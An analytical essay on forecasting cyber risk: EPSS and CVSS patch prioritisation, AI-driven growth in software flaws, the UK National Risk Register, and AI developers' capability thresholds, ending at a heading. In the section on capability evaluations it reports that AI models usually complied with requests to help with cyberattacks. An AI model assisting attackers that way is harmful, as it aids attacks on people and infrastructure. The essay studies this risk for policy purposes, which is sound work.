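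Two measures describe how well a patching rule works. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule would have patched. Efficiency is the share of patched flaws that attackers went on to exploit. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 20 of them in the next month. If the firm patches the 550 most severe flaws, including 16 of the 20, its coverage is 80% and its efficiency is 3%. If it patches the 50 with the highest predicted likelihood of exploitation, including 12 of the 20, coverage falls to 60% but efficiency rises to 24%. The second rule misses four more exploited flaws but requires 500 fewer patches, so the firm could use the spare effort to patch flaws further down the list.

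Version 5 of EPSS, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which develops the model, compared it with version 4 on the same data from May 2026. On the company's measure, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1, version 5 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4.

### The two scores on the same budget

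An outside test of version 4 was less favourable to EPSS, though EPSS still performed better overall. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ranked flaws by each score as it stood 30 days after publication and took the top 5% of each ranking. They counted how many of these flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days.

| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
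|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws in each top 5% | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from a random 5% | 2 | 0.6 |

For 2025, coverage was 40% for EPSS and 12.5% for CVSS. Efficiency was below 1% for both, partly because the catalogue is short and partly because EPSS predicts any exploitation within 30 days rather than a listing in the catalogue.

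Severity did badly partly because so many flaws share a score. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 at the cut-off, and only 1,678 of them could be included. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by publication date, but even the best possible choice would have raised the CVSS total only from 5 to 9. In early 2026, the CVSS total could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on which tied flaws were chosen, so its lead of one means little.

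The drop in EPSS's coverage from 40% to 27% might mean that the model, trained a year earlier, was becoming outdated, or it might be chance. If the true coverage were still 40%, EPSS would catch three or fewer of 11 exploited flaws about 30% of the time.

### Flaws that attackers have already used

The catalogue in that test belongs to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which set it up in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to fix every flaw on it. A listing means that somebody has already exploited the flaw, so no forecast is needed. But the catalogue is incomplete. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, recorded on machines the company had set up as bait. Only 12 of those flaws were in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck keeps a longer list of its own.

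*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), published by NIST, proposes a way to estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from lists of known ones. The method uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to calculate the probability that attackers have already exploited it, as the security company Greenbone explains. If EPSS gave a flaw a 5% chance of exploitation in each of the last twelve 30-day periods, the chance that nobody exploited it in any of them is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that somebody did. Adding up these probabilities over all flaws gives an expected number of exploited flaws, which analysts can compare with the number on a list.

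The arithmetic assumes that the chance of exploitation each month doesn't depend on what happened in earlier months. But a flaw that attackers ignored for eleven months is probably one they don't want, so its chance of being exploited in the twelfth is lower than 5%. Any error in EPSS also builds up over time. Mell and Spring acknowledged that they needed industry data to find out how well the measure performs.

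These sources give very different base rates. About 0.1% of the flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 test entered CISA's catalogue during the 180 days, while the 5% figure covers all known flaws and any exploitation. VulnCheck's 1.4% figure is the number of flaws newly found to be exploited in a period, divided by the number published in that period. It appeared in much of the 2026 news about AI and software flaws.

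### A steady share of a growing total

By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws that year, over twice the 2025 total, and attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4% (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). Another count found 97,664 flaws, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (quoted in KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026).

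The number of CVEs grew faster than forecasters expected. In February, FIRST forecast a median of about 59,000 for the year, with a 90% interval reaching nearly 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June it expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The wide February interval, which included the June figure, was more useful than either central estimate.

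If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

Something close to that happened within 2026. In the first half of the year VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws, or about 80 a month. By 13 November the total was 1,363, so it had added 868 in four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. The number of flaws published each month rose about as fast, which is why the share barely moved. (This assumes that VulnCheck counted the same way throughout.)

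The rise is smaller when compared with 2025. VulnCheck found 884 newly exploited flaws that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and the 2026 figure was already 54% higher by mid-November. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that were exploited fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. If the share had stayed at its 2025 average, attackers would have exploited about 1,840 flaws by November 2026.

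The reason the share fell matters for forecasting. If a shortage of attackers limits exploitation, extra flaws make little difference, because the same people just have more to choose from. The first half of 2026 fit this explanation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that newly exploited flaws rose 10% on the previous six months, while published flaws rose 45%. The months after June fit much less well. Either more people were attacking or each attacker was exploiting more flaws, and a count of exploited flaws can't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show how many victims each flaw led to.

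The percentage is a rough guide. VulnCheck found that fewer than half of the 884 flaws counted for 2025 had identifiers from that year, so the numerator includes many old flaws while the denominator includes only new ones. The denominator has also grown because more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, a change unrelated to how dangerous the flaws are. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide one count by the other.

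Attackers seem about as likely to exploit flaws found by AI as any others. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos model to find flaws. The extra flaws had about the same EPSS scores as those found earlier, relative to two comparison groups. But that result depends on EPSS being as accurate for flaws found by AI as for others, and attackers had exploited too few of the AI-found flaws to test this.

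### Whether faster attacks make the predictions obsolete

Some security researchers think AI has made this kind of forecasting pointless, because attackers now act before a score can help. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites data in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. A Recorded Future adviser quoted in Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) said the average fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. VulnCheck's median is far longer, at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

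These figures cannot all describe the same set of flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers exploit for the first time, which lengthens its median. Grouping flaws by year of publication shortens the times for recent years, because by 2026 no flaw published in 2025 could have gone two years before its first attack.

VulnCheck's full breakdown is more informative than any of the medians:

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
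|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80 mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than two years old. The share exploited within a month of publication was almost the same in both periods, at 38% and 39%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that attackers now exploit new flaws faster, although VulnCheck told reporters that the delay had shortened again since the summer.

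A likelihood score can't help with flaws that attackers exploit before publication, and there were already many of these in 2025. Of the 130 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 sample that entered CISA's catalogue within about six months of publication, 70 were there by the end of the first week. Their test left those out because there was nothing left to predict. A week after publication, CVSS and EPSS each caught 10 of the 22 flaws that CISA listed over the next three weeks. All of EPSS's advantage came from the 38 listed later, of which it caught 13 and CVSS caught 4. EPSS was therefore most useful for slower attacks, which are still common.

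AI could also weaken the link between the EPSS model's inputs and what attackers do. Published exploit code has been a useful warning sign because most attackers could not write their own, but an attacker whose AI system writes it has less need to wait. *FORGE* (2026) tried to exploit flaws automatically, at a cost of about $1.50 per flaw, and succeeded about equally often whether their EPSS scores were high or low. At that price, an attempt on every flaw published in 2025 would have cost about $72,000. A low score therefore means that attackers have tended not to bother with similar flaws, not that the flaw is hard to exploit. Some attackers may have held back only because of the work involved.

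The warning signs are also becoming less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that fake exploit code written by AI is now common for high-profile flaws. Attackers can read EPSS scores too, so one who wants to get past a well-run company might pick a flaw with a low score, as in Brown and Cox's example of the published ranking.

The model updates a flaw's score within a day or so of new information about it. For example, CVE-2025-68613, a flaw from December 2025, had a score of 3.5% a week after publication and 64% after 30 days, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. The model takes longer to adapt to a change in how attackers choose flaws, because its developers have to retrain it. They must first wait 30 days to see which predictions came true, so even monthly retraining would leave the model a month or two behind. In practice, 15 months passed between versions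 4 and 5.

That delay has done limited damage so far. When Empirical Security compared version 4 with version 5, version 4 was more than a year old and still scored about 20 times as high as random guessing. Version 5 did better, but its methods and data had also improved, so version 4's age explains at most part of the gap. Neither result covers the second half of 2026, when the number of newly exploited flaws rose fastest.

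For now, the evidence supports using EPSS to decide what to patch over the coming weeks, but not to decide what can safely stay exposed to the internet today. In June 2026, CISA adopted a mixed approach in *BOD 26-04*, a directive to federal agencies. It sets deadlines based on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker would get partial or total control. The last criterion is about impact and the others are mostly about likelihood. An agency can often assess all four on the day a flaw becomes public, without a model of past attacks.

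In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Three days can still be too long. When VulnCheck published flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators, the first attempt to exploit them on its bait machines came 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the public database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device months earlier, so the only immediate protection was to take it off the public internet.

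## The UK National Risk Register and how it rates malicious threats

Governments also have to plan for attacks that have happened rarely or never, so they can't estimate the likelihood from a daily record. The UK government rates such attacks on the same scales as floods, heatwaves and pandemics, and publishes the results in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It lists 95 risks and gives most of them separate scores for likelihood and impact.

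### One scenario and one square for each risk

Officials begin by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, it is an unknown disease that makes up to half the population ill. Officials score the harm the scenario would do, then estimate the chance that it happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, or five years for all others. Malicious risks have a shorter period because they can change much more quickly. The impact and likelihood scores place each risk on a five-by-five grid.

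| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact score also reflects harm in other areas, such as essential services and security, so a risk can score highly with few deaths.

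Officials choose the scenario first, so the likelihood covers only events of about that severity. They give their scenario for a cyberattack on water infrastructure a 5–25% chance over two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Serious cyberattacks in general are far more common. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, counted 80 "nationally significant" ones in its latest reporting year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the register gives one point on each risk's curve. If AI made small attacks on water companies ten times as common but didn't change the likelihood or impact of the worst case, the rating would stay the same.

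The choice of scenario can lower the likelihood score even when attacks become more likely. Suppose a kind of cyberattack has a 10% chance of costing at least £500 million in the next two years and a 0.1% chance of costing at least £5 billion. Officials exclude the larger loss as too unlikely and rate the smaller one, which scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. AI then raises the two chances to 20% and 2%. Officials now consider the £5 billion attack plausible enough to use as the scenario, so the likelihood score falls to 3 and the impact score rises to 4.

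Fixing the scenario suits the register's main purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. A hospital, for example, can't work out how many beds it needs without knowing which scenario it is planning for.

The different periods make risks harder to compare across the grid. An attack and an accident can have the same percentage even though the attack happens about 2.5 times as often. A malicious risk with a 10% chance over two years has a 23% chance over five, if its rate stays steady. If officials used five years for everything, any malicious risk now above about 11% would be in the top band.

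### Rating people who mean harm

For accidents and severe weather, departments estimate likelihood from data, models and expert analysis, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. For deliberate attacks, officials consider the attackers' intent (close to what other analysts call willingness), their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, which describes an earlier edition. An analyst could use these factors to work out how AI changes the likelihood of an attack, but the public register gives only the combined percentage. Officials also rate each scenario separately, so the grid doesn't show attackers switching between targets.

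The UK government's publications about AI mostly concern capability. In its guide to the register, the government explains that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier to entry. On willingness, the NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. That judgement covers people who are already hostile, but not the newcomers a lower barrier would let in.

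Cyberattacks are near the middle of the grid. The 2026 edition added attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that all three have the same scores, 5–25% likelihood and moderate impact. The scores may match because the government averaged them. It averaged its cyber scenarios into one entry in an earlier edition, according to ITPro, and the grid in the 2026 guide again uses a single number for cyberattacks. An average score can describe every scenario poorly. If one attack costs £20 billion and scores 5, and another costs £5 million and scores 1, their average is 3, the score for an attack costing hundreds of millions of pounds.

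The register groups biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The 2025 edition rates large-scale incidents of this kind as catastrophic in impact and less likely than a pandemic, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). This grouping could hide how much AI changes the likelihood of a biological attack. Suppose the group has a 1.5% chance of an attack in two years, including 0.2 percentage points for biological attacks. If AI made biological attacks ten times as likely, the total would rise to about 3.3% and stay in the 1–5% band. The separate pandemic entry, at 5–25% over five years, wouldn't show the increase either, because the government treats a pandemic as a non-malicious risk.

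AI does not have its own square on the register's risk matrix. The government classes AI, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses these risks by a different method. Officials responsible for a sudden risk, such as a cyberattack, must provide evidence of how AI makes it worse. The cyber scores should therefore already include AI's effect, but the public can't see how large officials think that effect is.

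The government also leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. In an earlier edition, it described conflict risks without scoring them, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could use a detailed estimate to choose a target, as in Brown and Cox's example of the published ranking, but it also means outside experts can't check the ratings.

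### Words that stand for percentages

In 1951 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked colleagues what they had meant when they jointly warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be invaded. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British intelligence analysts now avoid this problem with a "probability yardstick", which assigns a range of percentages to each of a few set phrases. Officials use it for malicious risks in the register, and the NCSC uses it in its published assessments.

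The table shows the yardstick alongside judgements from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

| Phrase | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | No judgement |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Attackers develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
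| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55–75% | The release of capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar ones |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI makes parts of a break-in more effective, so that cyber threats become more frequent and intense |

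Each percentage applies to a whole statement, and none of them is the probability of an attack. The NCSC was at least 95% confident that cyber threats would become more frequent and intense, but that statement would be true whether the increase was 5% or 500%. The "realistic possibility" judgement is conditional on what defenders do and concerns how vulnerable systems are, not whether anyone attacks them. The "highly likely" judgement is the most useful for estimating how many people AI enables to attack, but the NCSC gave no figure. Anyone calculating an expected loss would still have to supply all the quantities.

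The judgements are also hard to check. If attackers develop fully automated advanced attacks by the end of 2027, the NCSC won't necessarily have been wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. A fair test would check whether about 30% of many such "unlikely" judgements came true.

The yardstick works only if people repeat its words exactly. In November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware against UK power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The trade association techUK wrote in its summary that such malware would "likely" be used in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. That change lowers the probability on the yardstick from 80–90% to 55–75%.

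The Record reported that an earlier edition of the register used "highly unlikely" for anything from 5% to 25%, which is wider than the yardstick's range for that term. The 2026 guide labels the same band "High" when it discusses a pandemic. Both labels are defensible, since a 15% chance is low for most events and high for a catastrophe, but someone who read only the words would think they described very different probabilities.

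### Assumptions that last only months

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. VulnCheck's 2026 figures support this, since the monthly number of newly exploited software flaws more than doubled after June.

Official assessments appear much less often. The NCSC published its assessments of AI and the cyber threat in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The newest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. According to the BCI, since 2025 the government has been able to update a risk in the National Risk Register whenever it has better evidence.

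Frequent updates help, but officials still need to forecast how the threat will change within the two-year period, because they can know today's rate perfectly and still choose the wrong band. Suppose an attack happens at a rate of 0.05 a year. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one attack in two years is 9.5%, which falls in the 5–25% band. If the rate doubles every six months, the chance is 42%, which falls in the top band.

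RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the NCSC also judged that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Old equipment takes years to replace, so these flaws should still be there when today's assumptions about what the newest AI models can do are out of date.

### Two risks in one square

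Cox made the best-known criticism of grids like the register's in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. Many pairs land in the same square. Others land in different squares, but which risk is greater still depends on where each one falls within its bands.

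Three invented attacks, rated on the register's bands by cost alone, show both problems:

| | Likelihood over two years | Cost | Expected loss over two years | Likelihood and impact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 6% | £150 million | £9 million | 4 and 3 |
| Attack D | 24% | £900 million | £216 million | 4 and 3 |
| Attack E | 6% | £1.2 billion | £72 million | 4 and 4 |

C and D are in the same square of the grid, although D's expected loss is 24 times C's. AI could make C four times as likely without moving it to another square. E ranks above D because it has the same likelihood score and a higher impact score, but its expected loss is a third of D's.

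Cox found that mistakes like the one with D and E are worst when more harmful risks tend to be less likely. A matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. National risks often follow that pattern, since large disasters are usually rarer than small ones.

The top bands hide even larger differences because they have no upper limit. In the 2026 grid, a pandemic is in the same square as a failure of the drinking water supply. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, but a scenario can count as catastrophic with just over 1,000 deaths. Likewise, an attack whose likelihood rose from 30% to 90% would stay in the top likelihood band. The Record reported that the government did not divide that band because it considered all the risks in the register relatively unlikely. That reasoning will weaken if AI makes some attacks common.

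Defenders of risk matrices reply that a coarse grid is appropriate when knowledge is imprecise. Nobody has the data to say whether a crippling attack on a water company has an 8% or a 16% chance of happening in the next two years. A precise figure would encourage the overconfidence that reviewers found in the reactor study, while a band from 5% to 25% makes the uncertainty obvious. The ranking of risks may also matter less for emergency planning than for spending on prevention. The UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, and a hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or a cyberattack cuts off its power.

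This is a good argument for giving a range, but a range doesn't need fixed boundaries. An estimate of 3–12% is about as precise as the register's bands, but it crosses the boundary at 5%, so officials have to choose a square that leaves out part of it. For a large digital outage, the government did give a range that covered more than one band, with a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

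Whether a band is precise enough depends on the break-even likelihood of the defence that officials are considering. With the 5–25% band, they can justify a defence that breaks even at 2%, but they can't tell whether one that breaks even at 10% is worthwhile.

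## AI companies' safety thresholds and a $100 billion attack on the power grid

Whenever an AI company finishes a new model, it faces a similar decision about whether a danger is large enough to justify safeguards that cost money and get in the way of honest users. UK officials rate each scenario for likelihood as well as impact. AI companies also start from scenarios of severe harm, but they decide mainly by testing whether a model could help someone cause that harm.

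### How a capability threshold works

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, and most of these frameworks describe capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. To set a threshold, a company names a harm it considers severe, such as a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and then works out what an AI model would have to be able to do to contribute substantially to that harm. The company tests new models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

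The tests are approximate, so companies leave a margin for error. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get more out of it. OpenAI has sometimes added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, in case a model crosses a real one before the next full assessment. These margins allow for uncertainty about the model's ability, but not about how many people would misuse it.

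### Where the companies mention likelihood

The older of OpenAI's two frameworks covers the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. The current version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps roughly that scale, so $100 billion is about the smallest loss that would count. This version has two capability levels, "high" and "critical" (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

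OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Likelihood enters mainly through one of them, that the danger be "plausible". An attack with a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year and one with a 1 in 20,000 chance could both be plausible. The standard for safeguards is no more precise. OpenAI wants them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

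OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework on 28 May to show how it meets Californian and European rules. According to the framework, AI could make cyberattacks worse by lowering the barriers to entry for attackers or by increasing the impact of an attack. Lower barriers would raise the number of people able to attack, but the description doesn't cover how many would want to. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, but the framework contains none of these estimates. Its three cyber tiers describe only what a model can do. In the top tier, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

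Google DeepMind comes closest to including likelihood in its threshold. A model crosses the company's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm includes likelihood, but the company doesn't state how much harm counts as severe or how to calculate expected harm.

Google DeepMind considers likelihood mostly after a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff can then require stronger or weaker safeguards depending on how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The company treats a model that crosses no threshold as an acceptable risk, so a model just below the cyber threshold could avoid this review even if thousands of criminals wanted to use it.

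The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. Anthropic gives no dollar figure either. It uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

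Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

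One of those recommendations does concern likelihood. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. The change in likelihood is the right thing to consider, but "significantly" is vague without a baseline. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, a tenfold rise in the yearly chance, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, would add $90 million a year to the expected loss. A rise of only a tenth from 1 in 500 would add $200 million. Many people would call only the first increase significant, although the second adds more than twice as much expected loss.

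Anthropic also promises to publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. The reports must always discuss the absolute level of risk. They must also compare Anthropic's models with competitors' if the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to it. If five companies release equally capable models, and any one of the models alone would raise the yearly chance of some attack from 1% to 3%, each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though together they have tripled the chance. Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. Google DeepMind also allows its staff to take competitors' models into account.

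### What counts as a risk in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's older framework. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The NotPetya worm caused roughly $10 billion in damage, which is well above California's threshold and well below OpenAI's. The law addresses likelihood only by requiring that a risk be "foreseeable and material", and it sets no numerical probability.

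Any minimum size for a single incident leaves out the harm from many smaller ones. If AI raised the number of $500 million cyberattacks from 2 a year to 20, it would add $9 billion a year in losses without any attack reaching California's threshold. A new 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack would add only $1 billion a year in expected losses, yet it would count under both California's law and OpenAI's framework. The losses from smaller attacks still matter, but there are good reasons to treat the largest disasters separately, since a country may not recover from them, while police and insurers already deal with smaller crimes.

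The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity. Companies can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply with the act's rules for the most capable models. Following the code involves estimating both the probability and the severity of each major risk. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words. A company that chooses a matrix would face the problems Cox identified.

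Under the code, companies should then define risk tiers based on what models can do. A company can therefore estimate likelihood and still base its decision mainly on capability, as OpenAI appears to do under its newer framework. This is not surprising because, as GovAI points out, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and Europe.

### Whether capability can stand in for risk

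SaferAI's researchers object that without an estimate of risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. If an unprotected model would add $500 million a year to expected losses, a filter that stops nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help is worth up to $450 million a year. If the model would add only $1 million, the filter is worth at most $900,000. Yet the model could be equally capable and cross the same threshold in both cases. The filter is also worth less if the attackers it stops switch to another company's model.

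Lukošiūtė and Swanda made a related criticism in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), arguing that tests of AI models' hacking skills omit attackers' behaviour, such as whether attackers would adopt the tools and what they would gain. In their case study, AI models usually complied with requests for help with cyberattacks, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this use to be moderate, partly because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the accuracy finding is out of date, but a higher test score still doesn't show who will use the model to attack.

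Defenders of capability thresholds reply that a company can test a model's capability before releasing it, but nobody can run an experiment to find out how many terrorist groups will attack a power grid next year. Outsiders can also repeat a capability test. If a company had to estimate the likelihood of misuse, it could choose a low figure whenever it wanted to release something, and that figure would be hard to prove wrong.

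*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes a middle position. It recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. The likelihood of an attack would affect where a company set its thresholds, but the company wouldn't need a new forecast of attackers' behaviour for each model release.

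The choice of threshold can depend heavily on willingness. In a hypothetical example, a company decides that its model may add at most $100 million a year to the expected loss from $1 billion cyberattacks. That allows an average of one extra successful attack every ten years.

| Groups that would attempt the attack each year | Largest acceptable rise in each group's chance of success | Attempts needed to see one extra success, on average |
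|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 percentage points | 20 |
| 20 | 0.5 percentage points | 200 |
| 200 | 0.05 percentage points | 2,000 |

If two groups are willing to attack, the company could set a threshold that a modest experiment can check. With 200 such groups, the acceptable increase is so small that almost no affordable experiment would detect it, and the company would have to add safeguards long before a test showed a clear effect. How easy capability is to test therefore depends partly on how many people are willing to attack.

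This is a strong argument for the middle position, but that position still requires an estimate of likelihood, made earlier, when other people have time to dispute it. Companies must also revise their thresholds if the number of willing attackers changes.

### What $100 billion of damage would mean

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report by Matthew van der Merwe for the research organisation GovAI, examines an attack of the size specified in OpenAI's older framework. The report came out in July 2026, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. Van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack on the US grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage.

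No known attack on a power grid has come close to this scale. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If the outage lasted six hours, people lost about 1.2 million hours of electricity in total (200,000 people × 6 hours). In the $100 billion blackout, people would lose 16.8 billion hours, or 14,000 times as many. This fits GovAI's conclusion that the scenario is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

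Other researchers have studied attacks of very different sizes. Murray and colleagues model an attack on a large part of the US grid that cuts off about 1 million customers. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a scenario from Lloyd's, the insurance market, in which a blackout covers 15 states and Washington, D.C.

| | Without power | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | More than 200,000 people | Not estimated here |
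| Murray and colleagues' scenario | About 1 million customers | Billions of dollars |
| GovAI's scenario | About 100 million people for a week | $100 billion |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million people | $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version |

The cost per person affected is about $1,000 in GovAI's scenario and $2,600 in the Lloyd's scenario, or more than $10,000 in the most extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario. The scenarios are based on different assumptions about what happens during the blackout, so the figures could all be right. But the comparison shows that impact isn't always easier to estimate than likelihood. Two analysts who agreed on the number of people without power could still disagree about whether the attack crossed a $100 billion threshold.

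Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 18 experts in grid security about four kinds of attack, and the experts' estimates of both likelihood and impact varied widely. Their average confidence in many of these estimates was below 25%. Earlier technical studies of one of the attacks had also reached conflicting results.

### What limits an attacker

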